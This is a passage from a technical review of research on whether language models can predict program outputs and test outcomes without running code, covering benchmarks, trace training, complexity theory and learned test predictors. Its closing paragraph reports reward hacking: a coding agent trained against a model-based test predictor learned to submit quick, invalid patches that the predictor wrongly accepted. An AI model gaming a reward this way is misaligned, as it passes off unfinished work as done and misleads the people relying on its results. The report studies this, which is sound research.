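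That is possible, because the prompt is as public as the problems. The wording might instead have changed how much the model reasoned before answering. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings for the commercial models and didn't report the amount of reasoning. But this would explain the whole pattern only if the original prompt triggered more careful reasoning for the original inputs than for new inputs to the same functions, which seems unlikely without some familiarity. Memorisation therefore explains the 99% better, and about 80% is a fairer estimate of what GPT-5.2 could work out under those settings. Repeating the comparison at several fixed levels of reasoning would test this.

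Gemini 3 Pro may also have memorised the original answers, since a model that can compute an answer shows no drop when the problem changes, even if it memorised the original. Its scores on new inputs show that it didn't need to memorise them. GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, also beat GPT-5.2 on every kind of altered problem. Spiess and colleagues suggest that compression might have made GPT-5 Nano less prone to overfitting, but they didn't test this.

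### Training a model on execution traces

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 functions paired only with their inputs and outputs. This raised its accuracy to about GPT-4's level without step-by-step reasoning, but accuracy on the benchmark levelled off below 70%, even when half the training examples used the benchmark's own functions with other inputs. Among other changes, they suggested adding the program's state after each step to the training data.

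Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, did this on a very large scale, training the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model partly on execution traces, which are records of running programs. A trace alternates between the values of the local variables and the line of code that runs next, much like the table for the list function above. Variables that haven't changed since the previous step appear as an ellipsis to save space. The model is given the source code and a marked starting point, and learns to write the rest of the trace.

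The team collected traces from more than 120 million Python functions, with inputs generated partly at random and partly by another language model. They added solutions to programming contests and traces of unit tests from more than 21,000 packaged repositories, including some older versions of the code. They also had a language model rewrite many traces as prose, and kept only the rewrites whose final output was still correct. The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files, so training on them doesn't cover everything a real test can depend on.

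On CRUXEval's output task, the finished model scored 66.6% when it answered directly, 87.7% when it wrote out a full trace and 94.3% when it reasoned in ordinary language. The traces averaged 497 tokens (word fragments) and the reasoning averaged 1,164. Small errors added up here too. In a similar run, 96.9% of the states in the predicted traces were exactly right, but only 88.0% of the final outputs were.

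The team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters, adding one kind of data at a time, to find out which data helped. "Pull requests" are developers' proposed changes to a codebase, and "agent sessions" are records of coding agents working in a repository.

| Data included | CRUXEval output | CRUXEval input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
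| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29.3 points but left the share of repaired repositories essentially unchanged. The difference on SWE-bench Verified was 0.2 points, or one task in 500. Chance can easily move a score on 500 tasks by a few points, so the experiment makes a large benefit to patch writing unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

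WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B trained further on coding instructions. It scored 73.2% on HumanEval, a set of short function-writing problems, compared with 53.7% for the original. But Gu and colleagues found that the two models predicted outputs almost equally well, scoring 41.2% and 41.1%. Getting better at writing code therefore doesn't guarantee getting better at predicting what code does, or vice versa.

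Trace training may still help with predicting tests, even though it brought no gain on SWE-bench. An agent that writes patches can run commands, so it has less need to trace code by reading it. A predictor has to trace the code, and in a real repository it also has to find the relevant functions and follow calls between files. A score of 73.9% on functions of 13 lines or fewer is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do there.

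### Predicting the expected value without a program

CRUXEval covers what a program does, but whether the program passes a test also depends on what it should do. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests the two separately with problems from programming contests. Its execution task resembles CRUXEval's output task, except that people wrote the functions. The task has 479 examples from 85 problems on the website LeetCode, all based on correct solutions that run in roughly 1,000 basic steps or fewer.

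In their test-output task, the model receives the problem description and an input but no program, and must give the correct answer. The 442 examples use the sample inputs from 181 LeetCode problems. For the flawed `median` function from earlier and the input `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, the correct answer would be 3 in the execution task and 2.5 in the test-output task. A model that answered 2.5 in the execution task because of the function's name would wrongly predict that the function passes.

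| Model (2024) | Execution, direct | Execution, step by step | Test output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.1% | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | 45.9% | 83.8% | 66.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36.5% | 80.1% | 58.7% |

With step-by-step reasoning, all three models did better when they had a program to follow. This makes sense, because without a program the model has to find a method for solving the problem as well as carry it out. The two tasks use different examples, so the difference in scores only roughly measures how much the program helped. Across models, scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.96. That may be because stronger models do better at most things, and it doesn't mean that training on one task would improve the other.

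If the problem description and the input determine the answer, a wrong answer is a reasoning error, not a missing-content error, even when the program is hidden. Jain and colleagues left out problems with several acceptable answers, and thousands of contestants had already worked from the descriptions, which helps to expose unclear wording.

Memorisation is also a risk here, since LeetCode publishes its sample inputs with their answers. To check for it, Jain and colleagues recorded when each problem first appeared. GPT-4o, whose training data ran to about the end of October 2023, was noticeably worse at both writing code and predicting test outputs on LeetCode problems from November onwards. The same check isn't possible for CRUXEval because its problems all came out at once.

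Predicting the outcomes of hidden tests from a program and its description requires working out both what the program returns and what it should return. It also requires guessing which inputs the tests use. Neither LiveCodeBench task measures this, because both supply the input.

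## Longer runs, intermediate values and the effect of more reasoning

CRUXEval's functions finish after a few steps, but a loop in a real program can run thousands of times, and a model predicting the result can make a mistake on any pass. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much accuracy models lose on longer runs.

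Their 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these cases, 340 come from contest solutions, 30 come from textbook algorithms, and 30 are different inputs to a single routine in NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks.

Each case has four questions about the same code. Two are about its final output, one with an input that gives a shorter run and one with an input that gives a longer run. The other two use the longer input and are about the values of selected variables, one at a set point inside a loop and one just after the loop ends. The models couldn't run code or use other tools, and an answer counted only if every value was right.

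| Model | Reasoning | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
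| Qwen3.8 27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all four questions, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25.2% to 74.8%, DeepSeek's from 8.6% to 63.8% and Qwen's from 6.3% to 39.4%. These gains of 33 to 55 percentage points are much larger than the differences between most of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol may still have reasoned a little with reasoning "off", because that was the provider's minimal setting.

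With reasoning on, every model predicted variable values less accurately than final outputs, even for the same run. A question about values requires several numbers at once, and the final output may not depend on all of them. A model can therefore get one variable wrong and still predict the output correctly.

### What the longer inputs changed

Chen and colleagues compared each model's answers on shorter and longer runs of the same Python code. In 528 of 2,397 pairs, the model was right on the shorter input and wrong on the longer one, and in 147 the reverse was true. Accuracy was on average 15.9 percentage points lower on the longer runs (95% interval 12.1 to 20.1).

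With reasoning on, the counts were 339 and 26. That leaves 189 and 121 for the settings without reasoning, which are much closer to equal. Many of the correct answers without reasoning may have been lucky guesses, for instance on problems with only a few plausible outputs.

The comparison keeps the code fixed but doesn't isolate the length of the run. A longer input can also make the program take different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The questions about variable values change even more, because they add a stopping point to the code and require a structured answer.

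Chen and colleagues found that the length of a run only weakly predicted difficulty across different programs. Among Python questions of the same type, with the model and the amount of data in memory held equal, each doubling of the run's length raised the odds of an error by about 5% (95% interval −1% to 11%). Programs with more branching in their code weren't consistently harder either.

The NetworkX routine was hard for every model. It uses network simplex, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions correctly, but none of the 60 about variable values. The other six settings got no questions right. Ignoring extra spaces and line breaks would have added only five correct answers, so strict grading wasn't the main reason for the low scores. A single routine can't represent library code in general, but this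 result shows that a high score on contest programs may not carry over to the libraries that real tests call.

The experiment also can't show how accuracy grows with the amount of reasoning. Chen and colleagues had no record of how many tokens each model used, and "high" reasoning means something different for each provider. They also kept only one answer per question, so they couldn't measure how often a second attempt would give a different result.

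### A run of 1,002 steps

One of the contest programs reads a string `S` of 0s and 1s. It counts the substrings that reduce to 1 when a logical operation called NAND combines their digits from left to right. Here is its main loop in a condensed form:

```python
cnt0 = cnt1 = ans = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        dp0, dp1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        dp0, dp1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += dp1
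    cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1
print(ans)
```

The shorter input is `00110`. The values of `ans` after each character are 0, 1, 3, 5 and 9, so the program prints 9. The longer input repeats `01` 501 times, which makes 1,002 characters. It starts like this:

| Position | Character | `cnt0` | `cnt1` | `ans` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
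| 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

A loop invariant, a statement that stays true after every pass through a loop, gives a predictor a much shorter method than filling in the other 996 rows. Each branch increases the sum of the two counters by exactly one, so `cnt0 + cnt1` equals i after i characters. A 0 in position i therefore always sets `cnt1` to i − 1, and a 1 sets it to i minus its previous value.

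In this input, each 0 in position i adds i − 1 to `ans`, and the 1 after it adds (i + 1) − (i − 1) = 2. The first `01` pair adds 2, the second adds 4, and the third adds 6. After j pairs, `ans` is 2 + 4 + … + 2j = j(j + 1). This closed form gives the result without going through the steps. With 501 pairs, the program prints 501 × 502 = 251,502.

For the question about values inside the loop, the run stops after 501 characters, which is 250 pairs and one extra 0. At that point `cnt1` and `dp1` are both 500, and `ans` is 250 × 251 + 500 = 63,250. Someone who used the right formula but stopped one character too late would give 63,252 for `ans` and 2 for both `cnt1` and `dp1`, getting all three wrong.

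Examples like this help explain why longer runs aren't always harder to predict. A thousand regular steps can take less work than fifty irregular ones if the model identifies the pattern and applies it exactly.

Chen and colleagues tested the second half of that condition in a small pilot by giving GPT-5.6 Sol a correct invariant or similar rule for each of 12 difficult programs. Over three attempts per program, the number of correct answers rose from 24 to 26 out of 36 when the model gave only its answer, but stayed at 24 when it also had to explain itself. In some explanations, the model stated the rule correctly but then made mistakes in arithmetic, in tracking the variables, or in reading or copying the input. The pilot was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it showed that finding the shortcut was not the only difficulty.

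### What a model can compute in one pass

Current language models are built on the transformer, a network that produces each token by passing all the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Longer text gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. A calculation in which each step depends on the last can therefore need more layers than the model has. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result on the next pass and continue from there.

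Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much reasoning in steps adds to what a transformer can solve. They studied idealised transformers with the best possible settings and numbers stored to a precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. Earlier proofs had shown that if such a model answers in one pass, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size whose components do basic logic and take majority votes.

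The gain depends on how many intermediate tokens the model writes for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What the idealised model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only a very small (logarithmic) memory |
| About n | Among others, every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

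A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states, like a loop that updates one variable with a few possible values. For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that t intermediate tokens are enough to carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The tokens record what the machine did at each step, and the model uses these earlier tokens to determine what is currently in the machine's memory.

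These results don't strictly prove that one pass is too little, because nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). Most researchers believe it doesn't.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on a problem that resembles tracing a loop. The input is a list of rearrangements of five objects, and the answer is their combined effect. Each rearrangement is one of 60 possibilities. Under a similar unproved assumption, a single pass can do no better than guessing on long lists, and a guess is right one time in 60. Small transformers that learned to write the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of every length from 8 to 128.

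When He, Fan and colleagues erased those written steps just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Replacing the steps with filler text didn't help, so the models needed the content of the steps, not just extra time. Transformers that learned to answer directly could handle only short lists, though somewhat longer ones with more layers.

Models without reasoning also fail on tasks that one pass could solve in principle. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, named some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. Addition is within TC⁰, because a circuit can add many numbers in parallel. Yet large models that answered directly, including DeepSeek-V3, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 added over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, all with at least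 80% accuracy.

If errors on separate steps are independent and the model never corrects itself, GPT-5's result implies an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. At 99.9%, its chance of having made no errors would have fallen to 50% after about 690 steps. The large gap between reasoning on and off in Chen and colleagues' benchmark is therefore probably due both to the limits of a single pass and to current models not having learned everything that a single pass allows.

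### Why other experiments find smaller gains

*Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) compared high reasoning with low or no reasoning on 500 problems, half fairly simple and half taken from complex real projects, and found little difference. High reasoning improved output prediction by 2.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (from 52.8% to 55.4%), 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.4 points for GPT-5-mini.

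Differences in the prompts probably explain much of the contrast. Liu and colleagues told every model to work step by step and showed it a worked example, so a model with reasoning off could still write intermediate steps in its answer. Chen and colleagues asked only for the output. According to the theory, the result depends on whether a model writes useful steps, regardless of whether the provider labels them as reasoning.

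The problems differ too. Average accuracy for output prediction fell from 72.3% on Liu and colleagues' simpler problems to 36.1% on the complex ones, which involve custom objects, calls between classes and outside libraries. Longer reasoning may not help if a model doesn't know what a library function returns and the prompt doesn't include that function's code.

In other measurements, reasoning did help more as runs got more complicated. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) asked models to find an input that would make a program follow a given path. The best reasoning models stayed above 60% accuracy on paths with 10 to 50 branches, while models without reasoning fell below 40% on paths with more than 30.

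Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions, such as whether to repeat a loop, in each run of their altered CRUXEval problems. Average accuracy across 14 models was 58.5% for runs with at most one decision and 33.7% for runs with more than 27. But most of those models were small, and Gemini 3 Pro did no worse on runs with more decisions.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a limited reasoning budget. Its tasks included deciding whether a string contains more 1s than 0s and whether a path connects two points in a network. The number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used grew roughly in proportion to input size, and its performance dropped substantially when the researchers capped the budget too low.

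Tomlinson and colleagues also proved that this growth is unavoidable in a model of transformers that limits how much information can reach each new token. Under the circuit theory, the growth is avoidable for the first task, because a single majority vote solves it. GPT-5.2's behaviour is closer to the information-limited model. This suggests that a fixed amount of reasoning may be enough to predict test outcomes for short runs but not for longer runs of the same code.

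### Runs with and without a shortcut

No predictor can skip the work of a long run every time. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, shows that however much computing time one allows, some solvable problems need more. Tomlinson and colleagues apply this to reasoning length. If a model could always predict the result of a run after a short piece of reasoning, running the model would be a fast way to solve every solvable problem, including those that the theorem shows have no fast solution.

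Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds give a rough estimate of how many tokens a model needs to predict the result of a long run. If the run takes T Turing machine steps, no algorithm can shorten it, and T is much larger than the input, an idealised model needs at least about √T tokens, and about T tokens are enough. For a million steps, the number needed is therefore roughly between a thousand and a million tokens. The estimate ignores constant factors, which can be large, and a line of Python may take many Turing machine steps.

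The theorem shows that such problems exist but is little help in recognising them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that several common problems need a number of reasoning steps at least proportional to the input's length. To prove that a problem needs many more, such as the square of that length, researchers would have to prove limits on Turing machines that they have been unable to prove for decades. So someone who reads a loop and finds no shortcut usually can't tell whether none exists or they missed it.

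Some features of code make a shortcut likely. If a loop only adds up numbers, a predictor can add them in any order or in groups. A loop that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself from then on if nothing else changes, so a predictor can work out one cycle and skip the rest. In the NAND program, each 0 sets `cnt1` to a value that depends only on the 0's position, so even for an irregular string, a predictor can recompute `cnt1` at each 0 without carrying over earlier mistakes. A mistake in `ans` would remain, because `ans` is a running total.

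At the other extreme, a program might compute the cryptographic hash of a word, then hash the result, and repeat this a million times. Each round depends on the exact result of the previous one, and a single wrong bit scrambles everything that follows. Nobody knows how to skip rounds. If a test checks the final value, a predictor that doesn't already have the expected answer must carry out every round, and running the program takes far less computation.

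Many loops fall between these extremes. A predictor may be able to skip a regular stretch but still have to trace the part where the data changes the program's path.

### The halting problem and time limits

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) describes two results that seem to rule out predicting what programs do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

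Neither result prevents anyone from predicting a fixed test with a time limit. Both concern a single method that must work for all programs, however long they run. A test supplies one particular input, and the grader stops the program after a set time. If the limit is T steps, this procedure always finds the result:

```
carry out the program for at most T steps
if it finishes: compare its result with the expected one
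if it does not: the test fails
```

The procedure may be slow, but it always ends. Rice's theorem does apply to the broader question of whether a patch is correct on every input.

Real limits are usually in seconds, so a program whose running time is close to the limit may pass on a fast machine and fail on a slow one. Such cases belong with the environment errors described earlier, since the code and the test alone don't determine the result.

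Programs that never stop are easier in this respect, because they fail on any machine. Spiess and colleagues stopped each run after five seconds, and 36 of their altered inputs reached that limit, all from 11 programs with infinite loops. With the original CRUXEval prompt, Gemini 3 Pro detected the problem in 63.9% of these cases, GPT-5 Nano in 27.8% and GPT-5.2 in none.

Five seconds of Python can involve many millions of steps, far too many to write out. A predictor instead has to find a reason the loop can't end, such as nothing inside it changing the variable in its condition. As *CWM* points out, no finite record of a run can show that a program never stops, so learning to trace code doesn't directly teach this skill.

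Models can nevertheless be good at predicting whether a program will stop. Sultan and colleagues asked several models whether 2,328 C programs would stop on every possible input, a version of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.98 for programs that always stop and 0.97 for those that may not. GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, scored 0.73 and 0.49. About 66% of the programs always stop, so answering "stops" every time would have scored 0.79 for that group. GPT-4o scored lower than that partly because it often answered "unknown", which counted as a mistake.

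When GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program might run forever, it also had to describe an endless path through the code. An automatic checker accepted only 41.4% of these descriptions. In some of the rejected cases, GPT-5 may have reasoned soundly but described the path badly, and in others it may have guessed correctly. Performance also declined on longer programs.

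## Predicting real projects' test results with the tests in view

A contest program usually fits in one file, but a test in a large project can run code from many files. Taherkhani and colleagues based their questions on test runs from 12 Python repositories. The median run made 603 function calls, used 28 different functions in seven files and executed nearly 4,000 lines, not counting code in external libraries.

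The models in that experiment could open files but couldn't run code, and their accuracy depended heavily on the type of question. GPT-5.4, the best of the five, correctly answered 69.6% of the questions about the path through a single function, 25.6% of those about calls between functions, and 6.8% of those about which assignment supplied a value used later. Models often stopped tracing too early when Python ran code without a visible call, for example in a hook that runs whenever an attribute changes. Sometimes they followed the right path but reported a variable's value from an earlier pass through a loop.

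Two projects from 2026 measured how well models predict just "pass" or "fail" for tests from real repositories when they can read the tests.

### Twelve models and 435 test runs

Bogomolov and Zharov of JetBrains Research published *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* in June 2026. They ran fail-to-pass tests from SWE-bench Verified on the code before and after the developers' fix, so one test could supply both a failing and a passing example. They kept 435 examples after dropping those with too much code and removing some of the many Django tasks. A predictor can't do well by looking at the test alone, because the result depends on which version of the code the test runs on.

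Twelve models read the test and the project code it executes, then predicted "passed", "failed" (the test's assertion was false) or "error" (something else went wrong). The last two counted as failures.

Bogomolov and Zharov report precision and recall for failures but not the underlying counts. Their figures for all twelve models are consistent with 200 failing examples, which would leave 235 passing ones. The last three columns below are calculated from those totals.

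| Model | Precision | Recall | Failures found (of 200) | False alarms (of 235) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.987 | 0.735 | 147 | 2 | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.773 | 0.495 | 99 | 29 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.907 | 0.390 | 78 | 8 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.821 | 0.345 | 69 | 15 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.959 | 0.235 | 47 | 2 | 64% |
| Code World Model | 0.636 | 0.210 | 42 | 24 | 58% |
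| Qwen3-30B | 0.833 | 0.025 | 5 | 1 | 55% |
| Always "pass" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54% |

Ten of the twelve models found fewer than 40% of the failures. Even GPT-5.5 missed 53 failures, though it raised only two false alarms. GPT-5.4 also raised only two but found less than a third as many failures, so GPT-5.5's advantage over it came entirely from finding more failures.

Code World Model, which Meta trained partly on records of running programs, found many more failures than Qwen3-30B, a model of similar size, but also raised more false alarms. It found fewer than half as many failures as gpt-oss-120b. Training on these records may have helped, but it wasn't enough to make the model a strong test predictor.

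### Why models expect tests to pass

Bogomolov and Zharov attribute the bias towards "pass" to models following the natural-language meaning of code, such as its names and comments, instead of its structure. This invented function shows how that could cause missed failures:

```python
def last_page(total, per_page):
    """Return the number of the last page."""
    return total // per_page

assert last_page(25, 10) == 3
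```

With 25 items and 10 to a page, the last page is page 3. But `//` rounds down, so the function returns 2 and the test fails. Someone who relied on the name and description would predict a pass both before and after a developer fixed the rounding, and would be right only after the fix. Names and comments usually describe what code is meant to do, which is also what a fail-to-pass test checks. Relying on them therefore leads to many missed failures and few false alarms, as in the table.

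As evidence, Bogomolov and Zharov cite *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used the short functions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. When Lam and colleagues added comments that contradicted the code, the output predictions of 17 models that answered directly became 13.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Replacing names with placeholders lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench, where people had chosen meaningful names, but by only 2.4 points on CRUXEval, where every function is already called `f`.

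The experiment shows that text can mislead a model about what the code does. However, the added comments were deliberately false, the models are now old, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. Bogomolov and Zharov didn't test whether text also caused the missed failures in their own examples. They could test this by removing the comments, replacing the names, and asking the models again.

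The same bias could arise if the models' predictions start from the low failure rate of working projects, where almost every test passes. Suppose a model starts from a failure rate of 2%, and the code contains a clue that is ten times as likely in a failing case as in a passing one. The chance of failure is then still only about 17%, so "pass" is the better answer. Among the 435 examples, where about 46% fail, the same clue would raise the chance of failure to about 89%. The prompt didn't include the failure rate.

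If this is the main cause, the models may detect more bugs than their answers show. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and calculating the AUC would help check whether they do. Giving the models the true failure rate would be another simple test.

### Help from the selected code

Each prompt contained the code that the test would execute. To select it, Bogomolov and Zharov ran every test and recorded which lines it executed. They then gave the model each function containing at least one of those lines, along with the surrounding class definitions and the opening part of each file. They filled any remaining space, up to about 500,000 characters, with functions that the test didn't use. Up to 60,000 characters of the test file followed, centred on the test.

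This saved the models from searching the repository for the relevant code. It may also have given them a hint about the result. If a test crashes early, the functions it would have called next don't run, so they appear later in the prompt or not at all. There is no evidence that the models used this hint, but a predictor meant to replace running the tests wouldn't have it. Bogomolov and Zharov describe their results as an upper bound on what better selection of code could achieve.

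In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of selection helps. They took 858 assertions from the tests of 14 Python projects, hid each expected value and asked models to fill it in. They compared prompts containing the files that the test had executed with prompts containing files found by a standard keyword search, allowing up to 10,000 tokens of code in each. They also repeated the comparison with new inputs, to make memorised answers less useful.

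| Model | Original tests, executed files | Original tests, keyword search | New inputs, executed files | New inputs, keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 58.5% | 65.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.6% | 54.1% | 58.8% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 49.9% |

Having the executed files improved accuracy across all seven models, by 8.5 to 14.8 points on the original tests and by 6.3 to 9.2 points on the new inputs. Tripling the amount of code from the keyword search didn't close the gap. DeepSeek-R1's score on the original tests went from 58.5% to 58.3%.

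When a search misses a function that the test depends on, even a perfect reasoner may be unable to work out the result. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from missing program code, even though the predictor can see the test.

Letting a model choose the files may not solve this. When Wang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 which files a test would execute, it named only 35.7% of the files that ran, even with no irrelevant files in the prompt. Of the files it named, 95.2% were correct. Newer models that can search a repository may do better.

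### Room for only a few sentences

Bogomolov and Zharov asked the model for ten things in one prompt, including the test result, estimates of running time and memory use, and four ranked lists of up to 20 functions or lines. They told it to explain its analysis in "2-4 sentences" and to use this explanation to think before choosing its answers.

A model can't trace most real test runs in a few sentences, since Code World Model used hundreds of tokens on average even on CRUXEval's short functions. Some models can reason at length before writing the requested answer, but Bogomolov and Zharov don't report their reasoning settings. The two lowest recalls, 0.080 and 0.025, came from Qwen3 "Instruct" models, which have no separate reasoning phase.

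Chen and colleagues found large gains from turning reasoning on, so the low recalls may understate what some of the twelve models could do if they could reason for longer. Repeating the experiment with only the pass-or-fail question and several fixed amounts of reasoning would show how much the extra reasoning helps.

The ranked lists also suggest that a model can predict a test result without knowing accurately what happens in the whole run. Only 27% of the functions that GPT-5.5 listed as taking the most time had run at all, though some of the others may have been real functions whose names it wrote incorrectly. A model can sometimes predict a failure from one faulty line without knowing most of what runs before it.

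### SWE-World's virtual test runner

Sun, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-World*, trained a model specifically to predict test results. They wanted to train coding agents without setting up a working environment for every repository. File searches and edits still happened on a real copy of the code, but one language model predicted the output of any program the agent tried to run, and another judged the finished patch. Sun and colleagues call the second model a virtual test runner. Its input contains:

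- the task description;
- the submitted patch and the reference patch;
- the command that starts the tests, and the tests' code;
- lists of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests;
- a short analysis of the bug and its fix, written by another model that had seen the reference patch and the tests.

The virtual test runner reasons step by step, writes a report predicting which tests will pass and fail, and then gives a verdict of 1 or 0. Many earlier verifiers answered with a single "yes" or "no". Writing the report first lets the verdict draw on the predicted results of individual tests and shows readers which tests the model predicted would fail.

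Sun and colleagues trained versions with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, starting from Qwen2.5 models. The 21,000 training examples paired coding agents' attempts at other tasks with the actual test results, and half of the attempts had passed. Sun and colleagues then compared the models' predictions with real test runs for separate attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Precision for "pass" | Recall for "pass" | Failing patches rejected |
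|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, not specially trained | 74.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% | about 56% |
| GLM-4.7, not specially trained | 76.8% | 76.3% | 83.6% | about 69% |
| Virtual test runner, 32B | 75.4% | 77.9% | 77.0% | about 73% |
| Virtual test runner, 72B | 77.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% | about 72% |

The last column is calculated from the other three. They imply that about 55% of the patches passed, so always answering "pass" would have been right that often.

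The 72B version was only 0.2 points more accurate than GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model given the same kind of information but no special training. It wrongly accepted slightly fewer failing patches and wrongly rejected slightly more passing ones. Sun and colleagues don't give a score for the original Qwen2.5 models, so we can't calculate how much the training helped.

The bias towards "pass" was much weaker here. The 72B version predicted a pass for about 57% of the patches, close to the true share, and MiniMax-M2.1 for about 69%. Training on equal numbers of passing and failing examples probably helped. The reference patch may have helped too, since it shows a successful fix.

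The virtual test runner's 77.0% isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 87% in the JetBrains experiment, because the runner predicted whether a patch would pass every required test, while GPT-5.5 predicted one test result at a time.

*World Models as Execution Simulators for Automated Program Repair* describes a similar use for Code World Model. An agent called WorldRepair proposes fixes for performance bugs, and the model simulates their test results so the agent can rank them without running them.

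### Reasoning written from known results

A real test run shows whether a patch passed, but it doesn't supply the reasoning for predicting the result. Sun and colleagues needed examples of such reasoning for training, so they gave another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, both the virtual test runner's input and the true result. The model had to reason forwards from the code, as if it hadn't been given the result, and then copy the true result at the end. A further model removed explanations that were invalid or gave the answer away.

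This method can keep hard examples in the training data. If the teacher model had to predict each result by itself, and Sun and colleagues kept only its correct predictions, they would lose many of the examples it was most likely to get wrong.

However, giving the teacher the test result can bias its explanation. For example, a patch may fail because a function elsewhere in the repository returns `None`. If the input includes the failing result but not that function, the teacher may attribute the failure to a harmless line in the patch. The checking model could accept this explanation, and the virtual test runner would then learn to treat harmless code as faulty.

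Sun and colleagues compared training with and without these explanations, using 4,000 examples for each. Accuracy was 57.8% without reasoning and 71.2% with it. If the test patches were the same as in the table, the version without reasoning beat always answering "pass" by less than three percentage points.

The 13.4-point improvement may have come from what the model learned from the explanations about how patches fail, from writing out its own reasoning before each verdict, or from both. Training a model on the explanations but having it answer directly would help separate the two effects.

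Reasoning made little difference to the other model, which predicted the output of the agent's commands. An agent using this model solved 55.2% of tasks when the model answered directly and 56.0% when it reasoned first. Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent can often recover from a slightly wrong message by investigating further, whereas misreading one test can reverse a final verdict.

### When the predictor supplies the reward

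Sun and colleagues also used the 32B virtual test runner, without any real tests, as the reward in reinforcement learning. An agent received a reward when the runner predicted that its patch would pass.

With the version of the predictor that reasoned first, the agent's average reward rose steadily, and its success rate on real tests rose from 52.0% to 55.0% during this stage. With the version that didn't reason, the agent's attempts suddenly became much shorter after about 20 training steps. The agent had learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the predictor wrongly accepted, a case of reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the intended task).

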